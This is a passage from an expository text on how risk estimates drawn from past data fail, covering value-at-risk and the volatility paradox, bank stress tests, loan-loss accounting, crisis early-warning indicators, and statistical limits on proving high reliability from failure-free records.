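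Expected shortfall also depends on the data used to estimate it. If a bank uses the last 250 days, there is a 29% chance that the insurance hasn't cost anything in that time, in which case the estimate will be zero. O'Brien and Szerszen found a similar weakness at real banks. Their estimates of expected shortfall were reasonably close to the average loss on exception days before the crisis, but much too low during it. They cite research by Yamai and Yoshiba showing that expected shortfall needs more data than value-at-risk for the same accuracy, especially when extreme losses are common.

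### More borrowing when measured risk is low

So far the portfolio has stayed the same when volatility changed. But a low value-at-risk allows a firm to borrow and buy more. Suppose a firm has $100 million of its own money, and its rules cap its one-day 99% value-at-risk at $10 million. If it always holds as much as the cap allows, its position will be:

| Daily volatility | Assets the cap allows | Borrowed money | Value-at-risk | Loss if prices fall 5% |
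|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $430 million | $330 million | $10 million | $21 million |
| 0.5% | $860 million | $760 million | $10 million | $43 million |
| 2% | $215 million | $115 million | $10 million | $11 million |

When volatility halves from 1% to 0.5%, the firm doubles its assets and its value-at-risk stays at $10 million. A 5% fall in prices would now cost it 43% of its own money instead of 21%. The model may be right about current volatility, but the firm would lose twice as much if the calm ended. As in the Lucas critique, people have changed their behaviour in response to a measure.

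If volatility then rises to 2% and the limit adjusts to reflect it, the firm has to sell three-quarters of its $860 million in assets. When many firms do this together, their sales push prices down and raise volatility further, which lowers the amount of assets the limit allows and leads to more sales. Economists use the term "volatility paradox" for the idea that low volatility can make a crisis more likely. In *Learning from History*, Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer (2018) attribute the term to Brunnermeier and Sannikov, and an earlier version of the argument to the economist Hyman Minsky, known for the phrase "stability is destabilizing."

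Central bankers had described part of this problem before the crisis. *Cycles and the financial system*, a chapter of the 2001 annual report of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), warned that many risk measures implicitly assume present conditions will continue. Some credit models, for example, use share prices, so they show a lower risk of company defaults in a boom, when share prices are rising and volatility is falling. The ratings banks give their borrowers also tend to improve when few borrowers are defaulting. The BIS thought that these measures, together with people's tendency to give too little weight to unlikely disasters, helped to explain why banks lend too much in good times.

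The second half of the feedback, in which rising limits force banks to sell, is open to some doubt. Theories usually assume that value-at-risk responds at once to market conditions, so that all banks have to sell together. O'Brien and Szerszen found that the five banks' limits did rise together in the crisis, but only because all of them adjusted slowly, over months. They therefore doubted that such limits could produce effects as strong as the theories predict. Slow adjustment makes value-at-risk a poor warning, but it may also give banks more time to sell.

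Regulators can also limit the feedback by relaxing their rules. In April 2020, after the pandemic had disrupted markets and caused exceptions at many banks, the European Central Bank temporarily lowered one part of the capital multiplier so that banks could keep trading with their customers. This eased a penalty just after the models had failed, but enforcing it in full would have required banks to hold more capital while markets were already under stress.

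### Calm markets before banking crises

Danielsson and colleagues used monthly stock returns, adjusted for inflation, from 60 countries to test whether calm markets precede crises. The longest series ran from 1800 to 2010, and the sample included 259 banking crises. For each country and year, they calculated volatility over the twelve months to June, so that a crisis starting early in a calendar year would be less likely to affect that year's figure.

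Volatility that is low for Turkey may be high for Switzerland, and what is normal in one country changes over the decades. Danielsson and colleagues therefore estimated a slowly moving trend for each country, using only data available at the time, and split each year's volatility into two deviations from it:

low deviation = volatility − trend if volatility is below trend, otherwise 0

high deviation = volatility − trend if volatility is above trend, otherwise 0

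They then averaged each deviation over the previous five years. Suppose a country's trend is 20% and its volatility in those years was 16, 17, 22, 18 and 19%. The average low deviation is −2 points and the average high deviation is 0.4 points. In a country where volatility is always 18%, close to the first country's average, both deviations would be zero.

The researchers used a logit model, which relates these averages to the odds that a banking crisis starts in a given year. They controlled for income, inflation, public debt, political competition and recent crises, with separate terms for each region and decade. With these controls, the level of volatility was not significantly related to crises, but low deviations from its trend were. Each additional percentage point by which volatility had stayed below trend was associated with a rise of about one percentage point in the probability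 of a crisis, which is sizeable given that the average country had about a 2.9% chance of a new crisis each year.

The effect was largest, at 1.01 points, when volatility had been low for about five years. It was 0.64 points when the researchers used only the previous year and 0.84 points when they used the previous ten. They suggest that people need a few years of calm to change their expectations, but that after a very long calm, low volatility starts to seem normal and no longer encourages extra risk.

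High deviations in volatility also went with more crises, but the estimate was too imprecise to be statistically significant. The researchers couldn't rule out that high and low deviations had effects of the same size. Both effects were significant in emerging countries and in the whole sample after 1945.

Low volatility also helped to rank years by risk. Given one random case in which a crisis began and one in which none did, the model based on low volatility assigns the higher probability to the case with the crisis 76% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. On an older dataset of bank lending, low volatility scored 80%, or 85% with credit growth added. Low volatility also had some predictive value when Danielsson and colleagues forecast each year from 1981 to 2010 using only earlier data.

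A supervisor who acted on this signal would still get many false alarms. With a score of 76%, the signal might catch 70% of crises but also give a false alarm in 30% of years without one. In 1,000 country-years, with about 29 crises, the supervisor would issue about 20 correct warnings and 291 false ones, so only about one warning in 15 would be followed by a crisis in the year it concerned.

Much of the main model's fit also comes from its region and decade terms. Without them, the pseudo-R², a rough measure of fit, falls from 0.11 to 0.03, although the effect of low volatility remains significant. The decade terms are of limited use to a forecaster, who can't know at the start of a decade how many crises it will bring.

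The relation was absent before 1914, when stock markets mattered less to the economy and most banks were partnerships. It was also absent among 24 mostly rich countries between 1967 and 2006, whichever of two lists of crises the researchers used. They argue that this sample has too few crises to reveal a long-run pattern. That may be true, but those decades and countries are the most like the ones in which banks use value-at-risk.

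One of their checks is weaker than it looks. Since crises often strike many countries at once, they grouped the crises into 48 episodes and found that volatility had been below trend beforehand on average, a result just significant at the 5% level. But volatility had been below trend before only 27 of the 48, and without six episodes, in Argentina (three times), Indonesia, Mexico and Peru, average volatility would have been slightly above trend. Removing the most extreme cases after seeing the results is a harsh test. The separate estimate for developed countries is better support, because it includes none of the six and still shows a significant effect of low volatility.

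Danielsson and colleagues also looked for the extra borrowing that the volatility paradox implies. In data on 37 countries since the 1960s, credit tended to rise above its trend after long periods of low volatility. In data on 31 countries since the 1980s, the ratio of financial firms' assets to their equity also tended to rise above its trend after such periods, even after the researchers controlled for the amount of credit. Both results fit the theory, although the second rests on only 118 observations.

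These findings don't prove that calm caused the borrowing. Investors who expect governments to rescue banks may both trade more calmly and lend more freely, in which case low volatility would precede crises without contributing to them. The relation held when Danielsson and colleagues checked some other possible common causes, including low interest rates, but they couldn't rule out every one because nobody can assign calm markets to countries at random. The study also didn't use banks' value-at-risk figures, so it can't show that risk limits led banks to borrow more.

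### Safer assets and larger losses of output

Borrowing can also outweigh a real improvement in the safety of what banks own. Kuvshinov, Richter and Zimmermann (2022), in *The shifts and the shocks*, found that bank assets in 17 advanced economies became considerably less risky between 1870 and 2016. Over the same period, however, losses on those assets became associated with larger and larger output gaps, or shortfalls from what the economy could have produced. A later abstract of the paper adds that banks increased their borrowing so much that their shareholders' risk rose.

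A bank's shareholders can face more risk even when its assets are safer, because borrowing multiplies losses. If a bank's assets are worth four times its equity, an 8% fall in their value costs it 32% of that equity. If a second bank's assets are half as risky but worth twelve times its equity, a comparable shock is a 4% fall, which costs it 48%. Anyone who looked only at the assets' past performance would conclude that the second bank was safer.

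After 1945, but not before, returns on bank assets predicted economic activity better than returns on other companies' assets did. Kuvshinov and colleagues connect this change to increased borrowing by banks and by the rest of the economy. In the theory they summarised in a 2022 presentation, banks respond to lower risk from outside by borrowing more, which creates risk of their own.

The timing fits that theory, but banks also grew larger and made more mortgage loans over the same period, and either change could have made the economy more sensitive to their losses. Bank returns could also predict a fall in output that the banks did not cause, because investors who expect a recession may mark down bank shares before any bank cuts its lending.

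## Stress tests and other forward-looking measures in finance

After the financial crisis of 2007–2009, regulators began to rely more on forward-looking measures. Besides stress tests, these include accounting rules that make banks set money aside for losses they expect, and early-warning indicators meant to show when a banking crisis is becoming more likely. All of them still rely on past data, and their record is mixed.

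### How a stress test works

In a stress test, a supervisor chooses a scenario, such as a rise in unemployment, and uses a statistical model to estimate the defaults and losses it would cause. The supervisor then subtracts the losses from a bank's capital, adds the bank's income and checks whether enough capital is left.

Suppose a bank has $100 billion of loans and $9 billion of capital, and needs at least $6 billion after the test to pass. Over two normal years, 4% of its loans default, and it loses 45% of the value of each. It also earns $1.5 billion before losses. The result depends on how far unemployment rises in the scenario, and on how many extra defaults the model predicts for each point of unemployment:

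| Rise in unemployment | Extra defaults per point | Loans that default | Losses | Capital left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 1 point | 8% | $3.6 billion | $6.9 billion |
| 8 points | 1 point | 12% | $5.4 billion | $5.1 billion |
| 4 points | 2 points | 12% | $5.4 billion | $5.1 billion |
| 8 points | 2 points | 20% | $9.0 billion | $1.5 billion |

The bank passes only in the first row. If it later fails, the scenario may have been too mild or the model not sensitive enough, and the result alone isn't enough to tell which. Improving the scenario requires judgement about what could happen, and improving the model requires newer or more varied data.

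### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are government-backed companies that buy and guarantee American mortgages. In mid-2008 the mortgages they owned or guaranteed were worth about $5.2 trillion. From 2002 their regulator, OFHEO, used a stress test every quarter to check whether they had enough capital to survive ten bad years. By the figures reported at the time, they passed all 24 tests. In September 2008 the government judged both companies insolvent and took control of them, and they eventually received $187.5 billion from the US Treasury.

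In *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, Frame, Gerardi and Willen worked out how much of the failure came from the scenario and how much from the model. The scenario copied the path of house prices in Texas and three neighbouring states from 1984 to 1993. Prices rose by 2% over the first ten quarters, then fell to 11% below their peak. American house prices fell by 18% from late 2006.

OFHEO had fitted the loss model to mortgages made between 1979 and 1997 and never re-estimated it. To test the model separately from the scenario, Frame and colleagues gave it the house prices and interest rates that actually occurred. At the end of 2007, it still predicted a two-year default rate of about 0.5%, when the actual rate was about 2%. Re-estimating the model every quarter on the previous seven years of data removed about half the error after 2006. In data from before 2000, borrowers with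 down payments below 10% were about four times as likely to default as those with down payments above 40%. By the end of 2008, the ratio in the re-estimated model was 16.

The researchers then reran the test with each combination of model and house prices, to see when predicted losses would first have exceeded the legal minimum capital of 0.45%:

| Loss model | OFHEO's house prices | Actual house prices |
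|---|---|---|
| Original | Third quarter of 2008 | Fourth quarter of 2007 |
| Re-estimated every quarter | Fourth quarter of 2007 | Early 2007 |
| Re-estimated, with more variables | Near the end of 2007 | By the end of 2006 |

Correcting either the scenario or the model would have brought the warning forward by nine months, and correcting both by one and a half to two years. These results cover only 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, which were about 75% of the companies' business.

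Frame and colleagues are more forgiving of the scenario than of the model. No national index had ever recorded such a large fall in prices, and a scenario harsh enough to rule out any failure might cost more than it saved. But they criticise the assumption that prices would rise at first, because mortgages are most likely to default in their first few years. The old model is harder to excuse, although the law made changes cumbersome by requiring OFHEO to publish every detail of it.

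The test also covered only loans that the companies already had. More than half of the mortgages that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007, so a test at the start of 2006 would have missed them however good its model. A government review in 2002 had advised OFHEO to leave future loans out because any assumption about them would be speculative. The objection is fair, but leaving them out amounts to assuming that the companies would stop doing business.

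### The 2010 European test and the 2009 US test

In July 2010 European supervisors published a stress test of 91 banks that together held 65% of the European Union's bank assets. CEBS, the committee that coordinated the supervisors, reported in *Aggregate outcome of the 2010 EU wide stress test exercise* (2010) that seven banks fell below the pass mark, a capital ratio of 6%, and needed €3.5 billion in capital between them. Analysts had estimated a shortfall of up to €90 billion, according to The Irish Times' *AIB and Bank of Ireland pass EU-wide stress tests*.

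Ireland's two biggest banks both passed, Bank of Ireland with €933 million more capital than it needed and Allied Irish Banks (AIB) with €352 million more, according to The Irish Times' *Bank shares rise on stress tests*. The Irish Times' *Bank of Ireland and AIB make the cut* explained that AIB's pass assumed it would raise €7.4 billion that the Irish regulator had already demanded. By the end of November, both banks were waiting for bailouts from the EU and the International Monetary Fund, according to Mail & Guardian's *Irish case casts doubt on EU bank's stress test* (2010).

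The European Central Bank had fitted its loss models to data from 1991 to 2009, which included the worst of the crisis, so old data were probably not the main problem this time. But the scenario for Ireland was mild. The Irish economy had shrunk by 7.1% in 2009, and in the adverse scenario it shrank by 2.1% in 2010 and then grew by 1.0%. Under that scenario, the models put the probability of default on Irish mortgages only 3.6% higher than in 2009, which would raise a probability of 5%, for example, to 5.2%. The increase for German mortgages was 36.2%.

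A small increase in default probabilities could be defended, since an economy that has already collapsed may have less far to fall. But the increase was applied to probabilities from the end of 2009, which would have been too low if a bank had been slow to recognise its bad loans. The test would then have understated that bank's losses. CEBS also didn't test directly whether banks could run out of cash, and it assumed that no government would default. Ireland's central bank ran its own test in March 2011, and *Irish banks pass tests but markets unlikely to be moved*, in The Irish Times, judged that it went much further.

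The US test of early 2009 was more successful. Investors no longer believed the loan losses banks were reporting, which the Atlanta Fed argues made a stress test necessary. Supervisors tested the 19 largest banking groups. Frame and colleagues write that people widely considered the results credible and that the test reduced uncertainty about the banks. The Federal Reserve soon made such tests annual.

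However, the US Treasury had offered capital to any bank that failed the test and couldn't raise the money privately, an offer that Frame and colleagues call critical to the test's success. Without such an offer, supervisors who announce that a large bank is short of capital may start a run on it, which gives them a reason to be lenient. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the reassurance came from the test and how much from the Treasury's offer. The supervisors were also measuring the damage from a crisis that had already begun, which is easier than detecting risk while markets are calm.

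### Incurred and expected loan losses

A bank's allowance is money set aside for bad loans, and adding to it reduces the bank's profit and capital. Under the older incurred-loss rule, US banks could set money aside only for losses that were already probable. They had low allowances before the 2007–2009 crisis and built them up during it, when they could least afford to. Allowances peaked around 2010, after the recession had ended. Loudis, Pechenik and colleagues (2021) describe this pattern as "too little, too late" in *New Accounting Framework Faces Its First Test*.

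Two newer standards rely on forecasts. CECL (current expected credit losses), which most large and mid-sized US banks adopted in January 2020, requires a bank to set aside money for the losses it expects over a loan's whole life as soon as it makes the loan. Under IFRS 9, the international standard that European banks use, a new loan starts in stage 1, where the bank sets aside money only for the losses it expects from defaults in the next twelve months. If the loan's risk increases significantly, the loan moves to stage 2, and the bank must set aside money for the losses it expects over the loan's whole life.

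The fast-growing lender described earlier had just made 1,600 loans, of which none would default in the first year and 10% would default eventually. The incurred-loss rule would require almost no allowance for these loans, and IFRS 9 would also require almost none until their first year was under way. If the lender loses half the value of each loan that defaults, CECL would immediately require an allowance equal to the value of 80 loans (1,600 × 10% × 50%). CECL therefore corrects for loans that haven't had time to default. But the lender still has to estimate the 10%, and if its data include only years of rising house prices, the estimate will be too low.

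The pandemic arrived within three months of the change, while many smaller US banks were still using the old rule. Loudis and colleagues, all at the Federal Reserve, compared the two groups. With allowances at the end of 2019 set to 100, their figures give:

| Banks | End of 2019 | After adopting CECL | June 2020 | June 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using CECL | 100 | 137 | 213 | 164 |
| Using the incurred-loss rule | 100 | – | 132 | 132 |

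Banks using CECL added more to their allowances, and sooner. Their allowances peaked in the second quarter of 2020, two quarters before those of the other banks. The two groups differ in size and in the loans they make, but the increase was larger under CECL in five of the six loan categories.

Provisions came earlier, but still after the shock. The banks' allowances were low and stable in 2019, and no forecast of loan losses would have included a pandemic. Much of the increase turned out to be unnecessary because governments gave households and firms enormous support. *With CECL in Force, Banks Remain Cautious on Loss Reserves* (Hintze, 2021) reports that JPMorgan released $1.9 billion of reserves in the last quarter of 2020 and still had more than $30 billion.

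Loudis and colleagues point out that the pandemic couldn't show whether banks using CECL would add to their allowances as risk builds up late in a boom. Banks would do so only if their forecasts worsened during the boom, which the American Bankers Association doubts would happen. Its magazine, ABA Banking Journal (2022), cites preliminary modelling by large banks which suggests that CECL would have made allowances rise and fall even more sharply with the economy between 2006 and 2010. The association represents banks that bear the cost of the rule, but its argument is plausible. An investment bank that in 2005 gave a house-price meltdown a 5% chance would have added little to its allowance, and would have had to add a great deal when its forecast changed.

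Critics also feared that larger allowances would make banks lend less in a recession. Loudis and colleagues found significantly slower lending in only one of the five loan categories they could compare, and in that category the two groups' lending had already been following different trends. But regulators had let banks phase in most of the effect on their capital. Now that this relief has ended, larger allowances may still reduce lending in a recession.

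IFRS 9 leaves banks more room for delay, because moving a loan to stage 2 requires judgement. In *Credit risk*, McCaul (2021), a senior supervisor at the European Central Bank, reported on the ECB's review of practices at euro-area banks. Some banks had downgraded borrowers but delayed moving their loans to stage 2. Others used only a few scenarios, which kept their provisions artificially stable, or had warning systems with "mainly backward-looking" indicators. Company defaults in the euro area had fallen by 17% in 2020 despite a deep recession, and McCaul thought it was too early to release provisions. Some failures had indeed only been postponed, but banks' bad-loan ratios stayed low.

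### The credit-to-GDP gap

Early-warning indicators concern a whole country's banks. The best known is the credit-to-GDP gap, which measures how far lending has risen above its trend:

gap = credit as a percentage of GDP − its long-run trend

The trend comes from a Hodrick–Prescott filter, which draws a smooth line through a series. If y is the ratio of credit to GDP in each quarter and τ is the trend, the filter chooses the values of τ that minimise

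Σ (yₜ − τₜ)² + λ × Σ [(τₜ₊₁ − τₜ) − (τₜ − τₜ₋₁)]²

The first sum grows when the trend moves away from the data, and the second grows when the trend's slope changes. The standard value of λ, 400,000, gives changes of slope so much weight that the trend bends very slowly. Analysts estimate the trend for each quarter using only the data available by then. If credit is 150% of GDP and the trend is 138%, the gap is 12 percentage points.

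Aldasoro, Borio and Drehmann, in *Early warning indicators of banking crises*, tested this and other indicators on up to 42 economies, mostly from 1980 to 2017. For each one they looked for the threshold with the fewest false alarms per correct warning, provided that it caught at least two-thirds of the crises. They also tested debt service, which is the share of income that borrowers spend on interest and repayments, measured against its own 20-year average:

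| Indicator | Threshold | Crises caught | Calm periods with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit-to-GDP gap | 9 points | 80% | 21% |
| Household debt service | 1.4 points | 68% | 13% |
| Total debt service, if property prices have recently been high | 0.4 points | 67% | 8% |

The scoring is generous because it counts a crisis as predicted if the indicator crosses its threshold in any of the twelve quarters beforehand. The ranking score is a stricter measure. It was 76% for low volatility and, depending on how far ahead the crisis is, 75–81% for the gap. But the scoring is harsh on the gap, which often rises five to seven years before a crisis, because Aldasoro and colleagues count such early warnings as false.

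The threshold is set using the same crises it is then scored on, and there were only 30. BIS's *Evaluating EWIs* (2018) shows how much a single case can matter. In the United Kingdom, a threshold of 9 catches the crises of 1991 and 2007, but any threshold above 11.5 misses the 2007 crisis. Giese, Andersen and colleagues also found that the gap had given good warning of past British banking trouble, but cautioned that this didn't guarantee future success.

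Longer histories support a version of the credit-to-GDP gap whose trend adjusts faster. In *On the long-run calibration of the credit-to-GDP gap*, Kauko and Tölö (2019) used almost 150 years of data from 15 countries and found that the best value of the smoothing parameter λ was much lower than the standard one. The 2008 crisis didn't dominate their results.

Warnings that Aldasoro and colleagues published before anyone knew the outcome are a better test. In June 2017 both the credit gap and total debt service were above their thresholds in Canada, China and Hong Kong. None of the three had a systemic banking crisis in the next three years. The researchers' rule of thumb was that a crisis follows about 50% of warnings, so three false alarms would occur one time in eight if the cases were independent, which is weak evidence against the indicators. The researchers had also warned that newer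 regulations might have made banks more resilient.

The trend is calculated from past credit, so an earlier boom can hide a new one. In June 2017, after Spain's lending boom and bust, its credit-to-GDP gap was −50.7 percentage points. Spanish credit could have grown by half of GDP without reaching its trend, although the trend would also have been falling in the meantime.

Recessions allow a second test because they are more common than banking crises. In *The financial cycle and recession risk*, Borio, Drehmann and Xia (2018) compared measures of the financial cycle (the long swings in credit and property prices) with the term spread, a popular recession indicator based on the difference between long-term and short-term interest rates. In a large sample of advanced and emerging economies, the financial-cycle measures generally gave useful information about recession risk and tended to do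 better than the term spread. This makes it less likely that the link between credit booms and later trouble is a coincidence in a sample of 30 crises. But the two tests aren't independent, since banking crises usually bring recessions.

### The cost of false alarms

Whether a warning is worth acting on depends on how rare crises are, as well as on how accurate the indicator is. In the study of low volatility, the average chance of a crisis was 2.9% a year, or about 8.5% over three years. The credit gap catches 80% of crises and gives false alarms in 21% of calm periods. The table applies these rates to 1,000 three-year periods, and its last column assumes that crises are ten times rarer.

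Suppose also that a crisis costs 30% of GDP, and that acting on a warning, for example by restricting lending, costs 1% of a year's GDP and prevents a third of the crises that would have followed.

| In 1,000 three-year periods | Crises in 8.5% of periods | Crises in 0.85% of periods |
|---|---|---|
| Correct warnings | 68 | 7 |
| False warnings | 188 | 204 |
| Warnings followed by a crisis | 27% | 3% |
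| Cost of acting on every warning | 256% of GDP | 211% of GDP |
| Crisis losses prevented | 680% of GDP | 68% of GDP |

The government should act on a warning when crises are more common, even though about three warnings in four are false. If crises are rarer, acting costs three times as much as it saves, although the indicator is just as accurate. The same calculation applies to forecasts of any rare failure, including failures of AI systems.

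The 27% is also well below the researchers' 50% rule of thumb. With these hit and false-alarm rates, the chance of a crisis after a warning would reach 50% only if about a fifth of all periods came shortly before a crisis.

The government breaks even when

chance of a crisis after a warning = cost of acting ÷ (share of crises prevented × cost of a crisis)

which here is 1 ÷ (⅓ × 30), or 10%. A more precise indicator helps, but not always enough. The combination of debt service and property prices would raise the chance of a rare crisis after a warning from 3% to about 7%, which is still too low. A cheaper response can help more. If acting cost 0.1% of GDP and worked equally well, the break-even chance would be 1%, and the government should act on the credit gap's warnings even when 97% of them are false.

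## What a record without failures can show

The lenders in the earlier sections had some defaults to count, but the operator of a refinery, a drilling rig or an airliner often has a clean record, meaning no failure of the kind that matters during the period observed. Dividing zero failures by the years observed gives a failure rate of zero, which is almost certainly too low. It is more useful to work out how high the true rate could be before a record this good would be surprising.

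### The rule of three

Suppose each trial fails with probability p, whatever happens in the others. The chance that n trials in a row all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the failure rate at which such a record would have only a 5% chance, we solve

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If n independent trials with the same chance of failure produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A trial can be a flight, a year at one plant or an answer from a language model.

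| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

After 1,000 flights without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3%. If the true rate were higher than that, a record this clean would have had less than a 5% chance. The chance that the rate is below 0.3% also depends on how likely the various rates seemed before the first flight, so it may not be 95%. The rate may also be far below the bound. A perfect system and one that fails once in 100,000 flights will nearly always have the same record after 1,000 flights.

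### Failures with a shared cause

If 100 plants run for ten years without an explosion, the record covers 1,000 plant-years, and the rule of three puts the yearly chance of an explosion at any one plant below 0.3%, provided the plant-years are independent trials. Suppose instead that explosions happen only in a bad year that affects all the plants at once, perhaps because of an extreme flood or a fault in a valve that they all use. The record then contains only ten trials, and the upper bound on the yearly chance of a bad year is 26%, no matter how many plants there are.

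If the plants fail independently at the bound of 0.3% a year, the owner of all 100 should expect to lose about one every three years, but if a shared cause occurs at the bound of 26% a year, the owner might lose all 100 at once, on average about every four years. The clean record is compatible with either. Falling house prices were such a shared cause for pools of mortgages.

Watching more plants helps when a bad year damages only some of them. If each plant has a 5% chance of an explosion in a bad year, a single plant will probably get through it unharmed, and its owner may never know that the year was bad. Among 100 plants, the chance of at least one explosion is over 99%. A large group therefore makes a bad year easier to notice, but it doesn't show how often such years will come.

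Engineers often guard against failure by installing two or three components that do the same job. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explained why this works less well for software. Some inputs are harder to handle than others, and two versions of a program are both more likely to fail on the hard ones, even if separate teams wrote them.

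Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each version fails on a tenth of those and none of the others. Each version then fails on 0.1% of all inputs. If the failures were independent, both would fail together on one input in a million. Instead, they fail together on 1% × 10% × 10% of inputs, or one in 10,000, which is a hundred times as often. In experiments that Littlewood and Strigini cite, a second version improved reliability, but by much less than independence would imply.

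According to Littlewood and Strigini, the Bell system's telephone switches in the United States reportedly met a requirement of no more than three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage on 15 January 1990. The switches all ran the same software, so any software fault was present in every one.

### Why testing can't show very high reliability

American aviation rules require that catastrophic failures of a critical airliner system happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even this requirement leaves a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. That figure is for one critical system, and an aircraft has many.

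Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long a test would take. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, which means that it fails about once in 10 billion hours. The expected time until the first failure depends on how many copies run at once:

| Copies on test | Expected time to the first failure |
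|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Testers can rarely afford to test more than ten copies of such a system. These are also the shortest possible tests, and longer ones would be needed in practice because an estimate based on a single failure is very unreliable.

Littlewood and Strigini came to the same conclusion by asking how long a system that hasn't failed yet will continue to work. They assumed that failures occur at a constant but unknown rate λ, so that the chance of getting through t hours is e^(−λt). Suppose that before the test all values of λ seem equally likely. After t₀ hours without failure, the high values have become implausible, and the weight on each value is proportional to e^(−λt₀). Averaging the chance of surviving another t hours over these weights gives

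chance of t more hours without failure = t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

If engineers start with no particular view of which failure rates are likely, a system that has worked for 1,000 hours has an even chance of working for another 1,000, but only about a 0.1% chance of working for another million. To have an even chance of running for a billion hours without failure, it must already have done so for a billion. A different starting view would change these results. But Littlewood and Strigini show that if engineers can test for only 1,000 hours and want an even chance of a million, they must essentially believe before the test begins that the system will last that long.

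Fixing faults as they appear doesn't shorten the test enough. The faults that cause failures most often tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less. Littlewood and Strigini analysed one set of test data from a military-style command and control system, in which nearly 12 times as much testing made the average time between failures less than four times as long. They also cite data on large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

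Butler and Finelli extrapolated from experiments on six small programs to estimate when repairs would meet the aviation target. The first program failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on fewer than 0.1% after its sixth. If the improvement had continued at the same pace, engineers would have needed to remove 23 faults, and finding the last one alone would have taken about 340,000 years of testing at ten inputs a second.

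Testing can be much more practical for a system that seldom has to act. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system received one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, the expected test time would fall to 1.3 years. They thought this would rarely help in practice, because aircraft flight controls process ten or more inputs every second, and systems that receive inputs less often usually take longer to test.

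Computers have become much faster since then, so engineers can simulate far more tests. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agreed that this had moved the limits. But a simulation is convincing only if it resembles real use and the program that checks the answers is correct. They also objected to readers who attributed a fixed limit to them, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, because what testing can show depends on the system and the budget.

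British nuclear regulators assumed in 1991 that safety software would fail at least once in every 10,000 demands, however good it was, so plants needed other, separate protection. That figure can be tested, since by the rule of three, 30,000 demands without a failure would support it. By 2011, however, the protection system of a proposed British reactor was required to fail no more than once in a billion demands, a limit a hundred times stricter than the one set for the Sizewell B reactor 20 years earlier.

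### What other evidence adds to a clean record

Most engineers have reasons to trust a system before its first day of use, such as a simple design or thorough checks of the code. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, worked out how far a clean record extends that trust. Their method needs only the probability P that the system has no dangerous design fault at all. If it does have one, each trip causes an accident with some unknown probability q. After m safe trips, the chance of another f safe trips is

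[P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^(m + f)] ÷ [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^m]

Nobody knows q, so the researchers use whichever value makes the answer lowest. A very small q would make an accident unlikely in future, and a large q would probably have caused one already, so the worst value lies in between. With this cautious choice, the answer depends only on P and on the ratio of f to m. For 95% confidence of no accident, their results imply:

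| Confidence beforehand that there is no dangerous fault | Further safe use that one clean year supports |
|---|---|
| 92% | 5 years |
| 82% | 1 year |
| 72% | 6 months |
| 50% | 10 weeks |
| 7% | 2 weeks |

After one safe year, someone who started with 82% confidence can thus be 95% confident that the second will also be safe. The earlier formula, which assumes no prior knowledge, gives only 50% confidence. If the second year also goes well, the period of justified confidence doubles, so a cautious operator can expand in steps.

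The periods in the table assume that the number of vehicles stays the same. If a manufacturer adds vehicles at a constant rate, the fleet makes the trips covered by the record sooner, and a record that would have supported five years of driving supports less than a year and a half. Bishop and colleagues give an example in which five vehicles run safely for two years. That record would support another ten years for those five, but only about ten months if the manufacturer begins adding ten vehicles a month. As with lenders, fast growth makes the record a weaker guide than its length suggests.

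A probability of 82% or 92% has to come from somewhere, and engineers may be wrong about it. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, give the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as examples of how badly an assessment made before use can fail. Even a little doubt can dominate the risk. In slides for a 2025 workshop, Strigini (2025) considered a system whose designers claim one accident in 10 million missions. If there is a 10% chance that their analysis is wrong and the true rate is one in 100, the average risk is

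90% × 0.0000001 + 10% × 0.01 ≈ 0.001

or one accident in 1,000 missions, which is 10,000 times the claimed rate.

Even a fairly short record without failures can make a gross error of this sort unlikely. A system that fails once in 100 missions has only a 5% chance of completing 300 without a failure. After 300 clean missions, the chance that the analysis was wrong falls from 10% to about 0.5%, and the average risk falls to about one in 18,000. The record is still much too short to support the original claim.

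### When the system or its use changes

All these calculations assume that future trials will be like past ones. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety equipment, accepts past experience as evidence only if it comes from an identical system in identical conditions. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, find this too strict. They write that small changes can make a system much less reliable but seldom do, so experience from before a change is still relevant, though less so.

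A change of use is easiest to analyse if engineers can divide demands on the system into types. The overall chance of failure is then

failure rate = Σ u(i) × q(i)

where u(i) is the share of demands of type i and q(i) is the chance of failing on that type. Like the loss-rate formula in the first section, this separates the mix of conditions from the system's response to them.

Suppose a system passes 3,000 tests, of which 1% involve heavy rain. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate for that mix. The owner then moves the system to a place where 20% of demands involve heavy rain. Only 30 of the tests involved heavy rain, so the failure rate in those conditions could be as high as 10%, and the overall rate could be about 20% × 10% = 2%. The bound is now 20 times weaker because heavy rain is 20 times as common in use as it was in the tests. For types of demand that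 never appeared in the tests, the record sets no limit on the failure rate.

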